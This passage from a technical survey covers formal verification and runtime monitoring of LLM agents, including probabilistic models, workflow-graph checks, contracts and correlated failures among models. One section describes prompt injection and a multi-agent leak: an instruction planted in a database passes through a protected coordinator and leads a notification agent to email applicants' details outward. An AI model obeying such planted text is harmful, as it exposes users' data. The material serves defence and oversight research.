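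Measured percentages are uncertain, so the researchers used a tool called FACT, which takes the counts instead. It derives a formula for the failure probability in terms of the unknown error rates, then finds the formula's highest and lowest values when the rates can lie anywhere in their confidence intervals. The resulting intervals were narrower with the guard than without it. But FACT was slow. Within a two-hour limit, it could handle at most three control steps, and only when the researchers left out every transition that had never occurred in the data. The ordinary calculation took less than a tenth of a second for 29 control steps.

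### Independent images and successive frames

Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the distribution of images does not shift over time and that the test images are independent samples from it. If the airport repaints its lines or the test set has too few images taken in rain, the confusion matrix gives error rates for the wrong conditions, and adding more images of the old kind would not help.

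Independence matters first for the confidence intervals. The network recognized 1,017 of 1,972 right-hand headings, which gives a 95% interval of about 49% to 54% if every image is a separate sample. If the images instead came from video, in runs of 20 nearly identical frames, there would be only about 99 separate views, and the interval would widen to roughly 42% to 61%. A tool that receives only the counts cannot detect this dependence between images.

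Whether errors are independent matters again when the aircraft is moving. The chain draws each step's error independently, but successive camera frames share the same sunlight, worn paint and dirt on the lens. If the aircraft is slightly to the right of the centre line and pointing right, two "go straight" commands in a row will take it off the taxiway. Without the guard, the model gives the first a probability of 19.9% and the second 17.2%, so the probability of both is 3.4%. If the cause of the first mistake always caused the second too, the probability of both would be about 20%.

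The guard's retries have the same weakness. If low sun makes one image fail the check, a second image taken a moment later will probably fail too. The model instead treats each failure as independent, with probability 0.179, so ten in a row have a probability of about 3 in 100 million and an abort seems almost impossible. The model also draws errors in distance and heading separately, although the same patch of glare could easily cause both.

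The error rates also have to remain valid when engineers move them from one model to another. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for systems that need several linked models. In one example, a robot helps a person put on a coat. A Markov chain computes the probability that the perception software correctly recognizes whether the person is comfortable, and a second model uses that probability to decide whether the robot should dress the person slowly or quickly. This probability serves the same role as a contract in an assume-guarantee proof, and it is reliable only if the software makes mistakes as often during dressing as it did in the tests.

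### Language models with known probabilities

A language model writes text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picking one. These probabilities depend only on the text so far, so if each state contains the whole text, the Markov property holds exactly and the probabilities don't need to be estimated from test data.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies this idea in a tool called LLMchecker. A language model can choose among tens of thousands of tokens at each step, so there are too many possible texts to check them all. LLMchecker keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, stopping when their probabilities add up to a threshold α or when it has k of them. It assigns the remaining probability to a terminal state that stands for every other continuation. A user-supplied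 program then scores each text, for example by counting male and female terms, and the model checker Storm computes the probability of reaching a given score.

In one test, several models continued "The player won because" for five tokens, with α = 0.8 and k = 15. Mistral-7B had a 3.65% probability of producing a male-leaning continuation and a 0.30% probability of producing a female-leaning one. In another test, Gemma-7B had a 33% probability of continuing the first words of *Lolita* with text very similar to the original, compared with 6% for the smaller Gemma-2B.

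These figures are lower bounds for the real models, because a discarded continuation might also have the property. With α = 0.8, the tokens kept at each step may carry only 80% of the probability, so the texts kept after five steps may account for as little as 33% of the total, or less if the limit k applies first. A result of zero therefore doesn't show that a model will never produce the unwanted text. In a two-token test on Gemma-2B, reducing k from 32,000 to 9 lowered the computed probability from 0.5% to 0.4%.

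The method also requires a lot of computation. The chain for Mistral's male-leaning continuations had 255,085 states, and building and checking it took about 13 hours for five tokens of text. An agent may read and write thousands of tokens to handle one refund. Each result applies to only one prompt. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with "athlete", "champ", "contestant" or "jock", the probability of a male-leaning continuation changed considerably.

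In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), the same researchers avoided storing the text by having language models play simple games with prompts that describe the current position and omit all earlier moves. Each state is a position in the game, and the probabilities come from the game's rules. They fixed the random seed so that a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Their tool prompts the model for a move in the starting position, adds every position the game might reach next, and repeats the process until there are no new positions.

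One game takes place on a frozen lake, a grid of 16 cells with four holes. A player who tries to move one way slips sideways two times out of three. Four of the five language models had at least a 96% probability of falling into a hole, compared with 18% for a small network trained on the game. The fifth, Mistral, had a probability of zero, but its chain contained only four states, too few to reach the goal, which is at least six moves away. The four states and ten transitions are consistent with a player that always answers "up" and slides back and forth along the top row.

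In a taxi game, three of the five models were certain to run out of fuel. In a simplified stock market, one model had a 15% probability of going bankrupt, calculated from a chain of 691 states. Another answered so slowly that its check hit the five-hour limit. The models had at most about 7 billion parameters, so these results don't show how the much stronger models in current agents would perform.

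The approach is exact for the games, but it relies on conditions that few agents meet. Most agents use their history. A different seed could produce different moves, and even with a fixed seed, the rounding differences found in deployed networks could change a close decision. When a model's answer isn't a legal move, the program substitutes a default, so the result applies to the model, the prompt and this substitution together.

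### Chains learned from agents' runs

For a working agent, engineers usually have to learn both the states and the probabilities from records of earlier runs, called traces. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), originally named Pro2Guard, describes a runtime monitor that does this in order to warn of a violation before it happens.

An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts relevant to the rule. Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The facts are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the ten minutes have passed. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts the moves between states in the traces. If 31 of 184 departures from one state led to the stove being on, that move gets a probability of about 17%. ProbGuard can also add 1 to the count of every physically possible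 move, so that moves missing from the traces don't get a probability of zero. This has a large effect when there are few traces. If the robot has left a state 20 times and three moves are possible, one that never occurred gets a probability of 1/23, or about 4%.

While the agent runs, the monitor looks up the probability that it will stay safe from its current state. If this is below a threshold θ, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. Wang and colleagues tested both responses on a simulated household agent using GPT-4o-mini, learning each chain from 30 traces:

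| Response | θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping runs at random would reduce unsafe runs and completed tasks by about the same proportion. With θ = 0.9, stopping cut unsafe runs by 94% and completed tasks by 82%. The predictions therefore contain some information, but much of the reduction in unsafe runs comes from ending most runs. Warnings worked better, preserving about as many completed tasks as stopping at θ = 0.3, with half as many unsafe runs.

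The researchers also applied ProbGuard to Apollo, a self-driving system made of neural networks and hand-written rules, with no language model. In all seven test scenarios, the monitor warned before the car broke a traffic law or crashed. The longest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, at θ = 0.7. But at that setting the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run, so its alarms did not distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones. The false-alarm rate was 75% at θ = 0.5 and zero at θ = 0.3. At θ = 0.3, the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, and three of the seven came less than a second ahead.

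Wang and colleagues calculate how many traces would guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a learned probability is within 0.1 of the true one. The household chains need 530 to about 100,000 traces, depending on the task. The driving chains need 185 to 1,016, but only for a weaker guarantee that assigns unseen moves zero probability. The stronger guarantee is impractical for driving because the car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time, which greatly magnifies small errors in the rare moves that matter. The experiments used only 30 traces per scenario, so they test whether the warnings are useful but do not certify the probabilities.

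Other projects update a model while the agent works. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a layer that observes an agent's inputs and outputs and translates them into transitions of a formal model. According to Dantas and colleagues, the layer learns a Markov decision process from these transitions and checks it during the run. Of the 38 studies they reviewed, only ProbGuard dealt with probabilistic safety, and none checked an agent's plans against PCTL properties with a tool like PRISM.

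Workflow models published in 2026 use larger steps, such as one stage of a review. *Constrained Process Maps for Multi-Agent Generative AI Workflows* (Joshi and Rudow, 2026) models the checking of chatbot replies about self-harm as a decision process. The states are a first reviewer, a triage agent, risk and legal reviewers, and three endings: safe, unsafe, or referred to a person. Each reviewer is a GPT-5 call with its own instructions. It labels a case one, three or five times, and the majority label determines what happens next. The label frequencies give the transition probabilities.

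On 112 test cases, this arrangement was correct 88.0% of the time with one label per reviewer, compared with 69.8% for a single agent. Most of the gain came from deciding cases that the single agent had referred to a person. Referrals fell from about 17 to almost none, while wrong labels fell only from about 15 to 12. The average number of unsafe replies labelled safe rose from 0.2 to 1.0, a difference small enough to be chance. Joshi and Rudow got these results by running the workflow and counting outcomes. They didn't check a PCTL property, so the Markov model mainly described the process.

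### When one state covers unlike conversations

Each learned chain treats many different situations as the same state. In the stove example, a robot that left the kitchen one minute ago is in the same state as one that left nine minutes ago, so the monitor gives both the same probability of breaking the ten-minute rule, even though the second is more likely to break it. The Markov property doesn't hold because what happens next depends on how long ago the robot left, which the state doesn't record.

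The resulting error can be large, as the refund agent shows. Suppose that the proposing model is always right on 90 of every 100 requests and always wrong on the other 10, because the records lack an earlier telephone refund. Testers who examine first proposals will still find that 10% are wrong, and the chain above will still give a 1.1% chance of a wrong payment. But the model now repeats the same wrong proposal after every rejection. If the reviewer has a separate 10% chance of approving it each time, it will eventually approve it, and the shop will make a wrong payment on 10% of requests.

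A chain learned from complete traces would give the correct rate of wrong payments. Each difficult request takes ten proposals on average, so 100 requests produce about 190 proposals, of which 100 are wrong. With this higher error rate of 53%, the same equation gives a wrong payment on 10% of requests. Whenever the probabilities are plain frequencies from complete runs, the chain reproduces the share of those runs that ended badly, so the shop could have found that figure by counting its wrong payments.

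A model is useful because it can answer questions that counting cannot, and here the merged state gives wrong answers:

- **Prediction during a run.** After a rejection, the learned chain still gives a 10% probability of a wrong payment. The true probability is 100%, because the reviewer rejects only wrong proposals and those come only from difficult requests.
- **A change to one component.** If a new reviewer misses only 5% of wrong proposals, the learned chain predicts that wrong payments will fall to 5.3%. They stay at 10%, because unlimited retries give the new reviewer enough chances to make a mistake.

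Handing requests to staff after the first rejection reduces wrong payments from 10% to 1% if difficult requests stay difficult when retried, provided that the staff can see the telephone records. If retries are independent, it reduces them only from 1.1% to 1.0%. The result is 1% either way, so the shop does not need to know which assumption is correct. Designs like this are probably more worthwhile than a more precise estimate of the reviewer's miss rate.

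Engineers can test for the problem by comparing what happens after different histories. If 10% of first proposals are wrong but 100% of second proposals are, a single "proposing" state can't represent both. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits Markov chains to agents' traces and makes its reliability figures conditional on statistical checks of that fit.

The usual fix is to add information to the state. ProbGuard does this for traffic laws with deadlines. If a car must start within ten seconds of a green light, the state includes a countdown of 100 steps, which records the history the rule depends on. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) recommends that a state in a business workflow include the current activity, facts about the case such as the status of its documents, the rough amount of money involved, and whether a person or a program is making the decision.

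However, each added yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, which spreads the same traces more thinly. Ten such facts allow 1,024 states, and 30 traces would leave most of them empty. *The Stochastic Gap* handles this by sending a case to a person when the data contain too few similar ones. LLMchecker avoids merging states by keeping the whole text in each one, which is why its chains become so large after five tokens.

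### What interval and parametric models can repair

Interval models replace each probability with a range. If between 5% and 15% of the shop's proposals are wrong, and the reviewer misses between 5% and 20% of them, the probability of a wrong payment in the original chain is between 0.3% and 3.4%. Small uncertainties can have large effects. In the board game, Volk and colleagues replaced the 1/6 probability of each die face with a range from 5/36 to 7/36. The best achievable chance of winning, previously 63%, could then be anywhere from 43% to 80%.

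Parametric models leave the rates as variables. The formula for the refund agent is a small example, and the shop could use it to set a target. If 10% of proposals are wrong and the reviewer rejects no correct ones, it must miss no more than about 4.5% of the wrong ones to keep wrong payments below 0.5%. The shop can update the answer whenever it measures a new rate, without building another model.

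Both kinds of model handle uncertainty about a number well. Whether they can also handle merged states depends on what the intervals represent. A confidence interval describes uncertainty about an average, so it shrinks as data accumulate. After a million requests, the shop would know very precisely that 10% of first proposals are wrong, but its estimate of 1.1% for wrong payments would still be far too low.

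An interval can cover merged states if it contains the true probability after every possible history. The worst case the tool computes is then a valid upper limit, even if the Markov property does not hold. But the shop's agent makes a wrong proposal with probability 0 for ordinary requests and 1 for difficult ones, so the interval would have to run from 0 to 1, and the model would give no useful bound on the probability of a wrong payment.

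Another option is to include the missing fact as a hidden part of the state. Storm can analyse such models, called partially observable Markov decision processes, in which a policy can use only what the agent observes. Volk and colleagues note that no algorithm can solve every such problem, although tools can often find close bounds. For the shop, each request would begin as either ordinary or difficult, and the agent would not know which. This model gives the right answers, including the benefit of handing over after one rejection. To build it, someone would first have to suspect that refunds made by telephone were missing from the agent's records, and then find out how often customers receive them.

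## Proofs about agent workflows that treat the language model as unpredictable

A proof that holds for every output the language model could produce does not need an error rate. For example, the refund shop's program blocks payment for any purchase with a refund already on record, whatever instruction the proposing model sends. A proof about that program still holds if the shop replaces the model.

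These proofs treat the model as a source of arbitrary choices, as in a Markov decision process but without the probabilities. They work only for properties that the surrounding program can enforce by itself. For example, they cannot establish that the shop owes the money, because the shop's program cannot check this.

### Checking a workflow graph before the agent runs

Many developers build agents with frameworks, software libraries for laying out an agent's steps and the permitted moves between them. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads this layout from four frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK) and converts it into a graph in a common format. Each node has a type, such as a model call, a tool, a router that picks the next step, or a human step. Tool nodes also list the names of their tools.

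Agentproof runs six checks on the graph. Five detect construction mistakes, such as a step with no way out, an exit the agent can never reach, or a tool node that names no tools. The sixth tests rules about human review, such as "human review before payment". Agentproof deletes every human step and searches from the start. If the search still reaches the payment tool, the agent can pay without human review, and Agentproof prints the route. In the shop's agent, that route is classify, propose, review by a model, pay. The shop could fix this by adding staff approval just before payment.

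Now suppose a developer adds a step after payment that checks whether the customer received the full amount and, if not, pays the difference. Every route from the start still passes through staff approval, so the check succeeds, but the agent can make a second payment that nobody has reviewed. To catch this, the analysis has to remember what happened earlier on the route. It can do so with an automaton, a small machine that changes state as events occur. For the rule "a new human review before every payment", three states are enough:

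- **Unreviewed** is the starting state. A human review changes it to Reviewed, and a payment changes it to Violated.
- **Reviewed** changes back to Unreviewed after a payment.
- **Violated** never changes.

The analysis then explores pairs, each made up of a node in the graph and a state of the automaton:

1. Classifying, proposing and the model's review leave the automaton in Unreviewed.
2. Staff approval changes it to Reviewed.
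3. The first payment changes it back to Unreviewed.
4. The check on the amount leaves it there.
5. The second payment changes it to Violated, and the route so far is a counterexample.

Computer scientists call this combination the product of the graph and the automaton. A graph with 10 nodes and an automaton with three states form at most 30 pairs, so the search always finishes, even if the graph contains loops. Since the model's decisions are unpredictable, the search follows every branch at every router. If it finds no violation, no run that follows the graph can break the rule. But it may report violations on routes that the agent would never take.

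Agentproof builds its automata from rules written in a small language with seven forms. None of these forms directly expresses that one event must come before another, so Agentproof relies on the graph check to verify a requirement like "human review before payment".

Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes, which they wrote themselves and seeded with typical defects. Five had construction mistakes, and ten had no human step, although some of those may not have needed one. These figures show that the tool finds such faults, but they don't measure how common the faults are in practice. The product search never examined more than 24 pairs, and it found a missing review that ten random simulated runs of the same workflow had not revealed. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 nodes, so speed is not an obstacle.

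A bigger limitation is that many agents have no informative graph. In a survey by Dantas and colleagues, 15 of the 38 studies check an agent before it runs, and most of these need a finite workflow fixed in advance. If an agent is one model that may call any tool at any time, any tool can follow any other. Agentproof would correctly report that payment without review is possible, and an engineer would have to enforce the review rule in the code around the payment tool.

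### What AgentVerify and Lean4Agent prove

*AgentVerify* (2026) also treats the language model as a source of arbitrary choices and defines the problem as checking all of an agent's possible runs. Its experiments, however, check recorded runs. The software maps each logged event, such as a database write, to one of about 120 states and tests the sequence against rules written in temporal logic. A pass means that one run obeyed the rules, provided the hand-written mapping from events to states is correct.

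The experiments used 15 invented scenarios, each paired with a safe version. Analysis of complete runs scored 86.67% for accuracy, compared with 80.00% for simple checks before and after each action, but the difference was not statistically significant. A version of this analysis that checked runs as they happened scored 6.67%, because many violations extended over more steps than it could track. Dantas and colleagues rate the study as having a high risk of bias, a category that includes preprints and early work with thin evaluations.

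Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, use Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Their system works at three levels:

- **Structure.** Lean checks the workflow graph for errors such as a step that reads a variable no earlier step has written.
- **Meaning.** Each step has preconditions and postconditions, and Lean checks that earlier steps establish everything a later step needs.
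- **Recorded runs.** Lean, ordinary programs or another language model check whether each step achieved its postconditions.

The proofs about meaning assume that if a step's preconditions hold, the model can produce a result that satisfies its postconditions. This assumption, called LLMExec, is nearly the opposite of treating the model as unpredictable. If the shop gave its proposing step the postcondition "the proposal is correct", Lean would assume this and use it to prove that the payment is correct. A language model also writes the preconditions and postconditions.

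The proof therefore shows that the workflow's description is consistent, which is still useful. Workflows that passed the check outperformed those that failed by an average of 14.80% on 50 hard software problems and 9.07% on 100 questions about AI papers. Wang and colleagues note that a workflow that fails can still produce correct answers.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

An agent reads emails, web pages and documents, any of which may contain instructions planted by an attacker. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In 2025 Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a design that prevents such text from choosing the agent's actions. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

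1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a short program that specifies the tool calls and any branches between them.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values such as an address or an amount.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and the people allowed to read it. Anything computed from a value inherits its labels.
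4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy and allows or refuses the call.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can carry out only the sequences of tool calls that the original program permits. Untrusted text may affect which branch the program takes, but it cannot add a branch, whatever the quarantined model outputs. The guarantee does not protect against a bad plan from the privileged model.

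In the refund shop, the untrusted text is the customer's message. The trusted request would be a standing instruction from the owner, such as "handle the refund request in this message according to our policy". A message containing "also send me your customer list" could not then add an email to the plan. But a customer who falsely claims that a parcel never arrived could still make the program take its payment branch, and a false amount in the message would reach the payment tool unless the security policy blocked it.

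*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, while completing a comparable share of tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues report less favourable results. With Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, CaMeL completed 49 of 97 AgentDojo tasks when there was no attack. In 22 others, the plan did not do what the user wanted, which a stronger model might fix. But the security policies also blocked at least 17 ordinary tasks, and a stronger model might not avoid that.

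CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they are poorly suited to expressing rules like "every ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed". Nikolaou and colleagues support such rules by turning the privileged model's program into a finite-state model and checking it against temporal rules before any tool runs. If a rule fails, the privileged model receives the counterexample and tries to repair its plan.

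In a computer-security example, their system caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL could not easily express, so the example demonstrates what kinds of rules their system can express. In AgentDojo, the system could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies before a run. Most of the others depend on facts available only during the run, such as who can read a particular file.

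### When one protected agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent could call a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants' details to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the details to an outside address.

The database agent and the coordinator treated this text as untrusted data and kept to their plans. The coordinator then put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent treats the coordinator's messages as user requests, so its privileged model read the instruction and added the email.

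In contract terms, CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, but the coordinator did not ensure that this held for the notification agent. All three agents met their own guarantees, yet the system as a whole leaked the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the guarantee fails for every system of this type that has more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data.

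The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, so the receiving agent's privileged model never reads the data. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% rate suggests ordinary testing could easily have missed the gap. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, although the drop was modest for the strongest models.

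### Contracts that hold with a stated probability

Code around the model can enforce a spending limit, but not good judgement about who deserves a refund. For such duties, a contract can instead state how reliably the agent performs them. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, proposes contracts with four parts:

- **Preconditions** must hold before the agent starts.
- **Invariants** are conditions on the agent's state during the run.
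- **Governance policies** are limits on its actions, such as a ban on certain tools.
- **Recovery** specifies what to do after a violation.

Invariants and policies can be hard or soft. An agent should never break a hard rule, but it may break a soft one if it recovers within k steps. The contract sets a probability p and a tolerance δ. The probability that the agent breaks no hard rule during the run must be at least p. The same bound applies to the probability that, whenever the share of soft rules it is following drops below 1 − δ, it brings the share back to at least that level within k steps.

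Recovery can make a large difference. If an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a violation. If it also repairs 95% of violations, the chance that no violation goes unrepaired is at least 95%. Repair helps more with an unprofessional tone than with money sent to the wrong account. In Bhardwaj's tests on seven models, compliance with even the hard rules ranged from 88% to 100%.

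When agent A hands its work to agent B, their contracts combine if four conditions hold. A's output must have the type that B expects. A's guarantee, together with a check on the handoff, must imply B's preconditions. The two agents' policies must not conflict, and A's recovery actions must leave a state that B can accept.

Combining the probabilities also requires conditional independence:

P(B succeeds | A succeeded and the handoff complied) = P(B succeeds | the handoff complied).

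The chance that everything works is then at least p_A · p_B · p_h, where p_h is the probability of a compliant handoff. With five agents that each succeed 95% of the time and four handoffs that each succeed 98% of the time, this lower bound is about 71%.

Conditional independence is the hardest condition to justify. It means that once B receives compliant input, nothing else about A's work affects B's chance of complying. Bhardwaj states that agents satisfy it if they use separate model instances or different providers, but these measures do not guarantee it. In the shop's double refund, the proposal passes every check on its form, but the proposing model and the reviewer make the same mistake because they share the same incomplete records, whichever companies supplied the models. Testing whether real agents meet the condition requires experiments on combined agents.

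How much a violation of independence matters depends on how the agents fit together. If all five agents have to succeed, the lowest possible success rate is 1 − 5(0.05) − 4(0.02) = 67%, assuming that each rate describes performance in that chain. Shared failures would raise the success rate above 71%, because they would fall on the same runs and leave more runs free of failure. The danger is greater when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. If both fail on the same runs, those mistakes go uncaught, and multiplying the two error rates makes the system look much safer than it is.

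Bensalem and colleagues avoid assuming independence. Their proposal has three layers. The user layer (U) checks a plan against the user's authority and the rules before the agent observes the world. The operational layer (O) checks whether current conditions are ones in which the system has approval to act. The functional layer (F) controls the actions as they happen. By the chain rule of probability,

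P(safe) = P(U) · P(O | U) · P(F | U and O),

where each letter means that the layer keeps its guarantee. This is exact however the failures depend on each other, since each later rate counts only the cases in which the earlier layers succeeded. With illustrative figures for a care robot, it gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 86%. Multiplying the layers' separate success rates gives 79%, and the lowest value consistent with those rates is 77%.

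The conditional rates are hard to measure. Bensalem and colleagues point out that the steps of a run depend on one another, so standard sampling theory does not apply, and that a new model requires new measurements. Their own example shows that even guessing the rates is hard. A second exact formula gives 83% instead of 86% because the rates assumed for the two formulas are inconsistent. They present another formula as a lower bound, but it omits a term for cases in which all three layers fail, which makes it an upper bound. In the example it gives 83.0%, while the exact answer for the same rates is 82.6%.

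### What a graph leaves out

A proof about a workflow graph doesn't cover what happens inside its nodes. Agentproof's graph represents each tool only by its name. If the shop's "look up order" tool also issues store credit when a parcel is late, the agent can give away money at a step that the review check treats as harmless. A tool that runs arbitrary code could do almost anything under a single name. The proof relies on someone having identified every tool that can make a payment, which Agentproof cannot check.

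Human steps raise a similar problem. In LangGraph workflows, Agentproof identifies a human step by looking for "human" in its name. It would miss a step called "manager approval" and raise a false alarm. It could also count a model call named "humanize reply" as human review, which is a more dangerous mistake.

Even a real human approval step does not guarantee that the person agreed. Nikolaou and colleagues use a rule meant to ensure that a person approves before the agent disconnects a computer from the network, but the formula requires only that the plan call the tool that requests approval first. Their example of a safe plan requests approval and disconnects the computer on the next line, without checking the answer. This is safe if the approval tool halts the plan when someone refuses, but the finite-state model does not represent that behaviour.

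### Rules that do not mean what their author wanted

One of Agentproof's sample policies is meant to ensure that someone approves new software before the agent deploys it. The rule is "tool:deploy -> F tool:approve", where F means "eventually", so approval can come when the software is already running. The automaton described in the paper is weaker still. It reports a violation only if a second deployment occurs before any approval, so it accepts a single deployment that nobody ever approves. One of AgentVerify's templates similarly requires a person to confirm a critical action within a set number of steps after it happens.

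The same mistake is easy to make with payments. The table applies three plausible versions of "human review before payment" to four short runs:

| Run | What the owner wants | "Payment -> F review" as Agentproof defines it | Every payment is eventually followed by a review | Every payment has some review before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review, payment | Allow | Allow | Reject | Allow |
| Payment, review | Reject | Allow | Allow | Reject |
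| Payment, no review | Reject | Allow | Reject | Reject |
| Review, payment, payment | Reject | Reject | Reject | Allow |

Each version gets at least one run wrong, but the three-state automaton for the top-up payment gets all four runs right because it requires a new review each time.

Automatic translation makes such mistakes easier to overlook. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark result in which only about a quarter to a third of translations into a planning language kept their meaning. Rates for temporal logic may be different, and they give seven of their nine main conclusions the lowest certainty rating. Still, a formula can be grammatical but wrong in any formal language. AgentVerify's translator produced grammatically valid formulas for all 23 main test requirements, but the right template was among its top five suggestions for only 18.

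Nikolaou and colleagues reduce the risk by having the language model choose from ten fixed kinds of requirement. An ordinary program then turns each choice into a formula. This prevents malformed rules, but the model can still choose "review must follow payment" when the user meant "review must come before payment".

AI systems now write very large machine-checked proofs, which makes proving easier, but someone still has to choose what to prove. A sensible precaution is to write down a few runs that a rule should allow and a few that it should reject, then try the rule on them before relying on any proof. Trying the deployment policy on a single run in which nobody approves the deployment would have been enough to reveal the problem.

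## Experiments on combined agents: correlated failures and inconsistent outputs

Bhardwaj's rule for combining contracts multiplies the agents' success rates, which assumes that the agents fail independently. The original paper did not test this assumption. Its follow-up, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), tests it by giving pairs of agents thousands of small business tasks and counting how often both fail.

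### A preregistered test with 18,000 tasks

Before collecting any results, the researchers wrote down their hypotheses, the findings that would count against them, and their sample sizes, model settings, main statistic and stopping rule. This practice, called preregistration, makes it harder for researchers to choose an analysis because they like its result.

Six generators produced the tasks, called missions, which covered retail and financial work such as applying a refund policy, adding up an order and screening a customer against a watchlist. One agent worked on the mission and handed over to another, and both had to obey every hard rule in their contracts. The researchers scored the results with ordinary code because a language model judge might have made the same mistakes as the agents, which would have distorted the measurement.

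The first agent always ran Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. The second ran the same model, a smaller one from the same company (Ministral 8B), or one from a different company (Google's Gemma 3 12B). Each pairing handled 6,000 missions.

| Second agent's model | First agent failed | Second agent failed | Both failed | Both, if independent | Both failed, as a share of missions where either did | Odds ratio |
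|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Different company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.4% | 107 |

When both agents used the same model, at least one failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of those. A second copy of the model was therefore very little help as a check on the first.

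The odds ratio compares the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed with the odds when the first has succeeded. It would be 1 if the failures were independent. The two replacements have about the same odds ratio, and the difference between them could be chance. The overlap column is misleading. It shows a higher overlap with Mistral Small for the model from a different company than for Ministral, Mistral Small's smaller relative. But Ministral is a weak model that failed alone on 757 missions, which lowers its overlap however closely its other failures match.

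Bhardwaj and colleagues repeated the experiment with two agents working in parallel and with three agents voting. Replacing the shared model significantly reduced the association in all six comparisons, two for each arrangement. Using a model from a different company did not consistently reduce it further. The odds ratio fell significantly further only in the parallel arrangement, where the overlap hardly changed. This went against one of the registered hypotheses, and they report it as a failure.

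The parallel and voting agents failed together even though they never saw each other's output. Joint failures therefore cannot all come from one agent's bad output spoiling the next agent's work, as might happen in a handoff. In the voting arrangement, two of the three voters ran Mistral Small throughout and served as a control. Their overlap stayed between 83% and 85% whichever model the third voter used. If a change in the tasks or in the provider's service had caused the main result, this pair's overlap would probably have changed too.

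### What the experiment leaves uncertain

The replacement models differed from Mistral Small in ability as well as in training, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of sharing a model from the effect of having equal ability. Separating them would require two unrelated models with the same failure rate.

Even after the replacement, Mistral Small and Gemma, which come from different companies, failed together more than twice as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Some missions were probably hard for all these models, or hard to finish within the limit of 160 tokens per answer. If so, sharing a model explains only part of the 90%.

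The models were small, and few businesses would use agents that break a hard rule on nearly 40% of tasks. In a smaller follow-up with 1,901 missions, the much stronger Grok 4.5 took the first role and failed on 1.7%, while Mistral Small took the second and failed on 5.9%. Both failed on 33 missions, the second agent failed alone on 80, and the first never failed alone. The failures were still far from independent, but 33 joint failures in a handoff between different models are weak evidence of how two copies of a strong model would behave.

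The study also has some smaller weaknesses. The researchers chose the odds ratio after seeing the data, although the statistic they had registered also showed less dependence when the model was replaced. They kept the registration in their own repository rather than with an outside registry, and one of them is affiliated with the company that develops the evaluated software. The code and registration are public, so others can check the analysis or rerun it with better models.

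### Which way the error runs

Let q₁ and q₂ be the two agents' failure rates. If c is the covariance of their failures, which is positive when they tend to fail together, then

P(both fail) = q₁q₂ + c,

P(both succeed) = (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) + c.

The same c appears in both lines, so positive dependence makes joint failure and joint success both more common than the products suggest. Whether this is good or bad news depends on what the system needs. For the two copies of Mistral Small, c is about 0.216:

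| What the task needs | Success rate if independent | Actual success rate | Error in the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents succeed | 38.1% | 59.7% | Too cautious |
| At least one agent succeeds | 85.4% | 63.7% | Too hopeful |

The preregistration described the product as "anti-conservative" for the handoff, where both agents had to succeed, but the paper's proof shows that it is conservative there.

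A payment goes wrong only if the proposing model makes a mistake and the shop's reviewer misses it. Multiplying the probabilities of these two failures underestimates the risk, because the failures tend to occur together.

### The refund agent with a related reviewer

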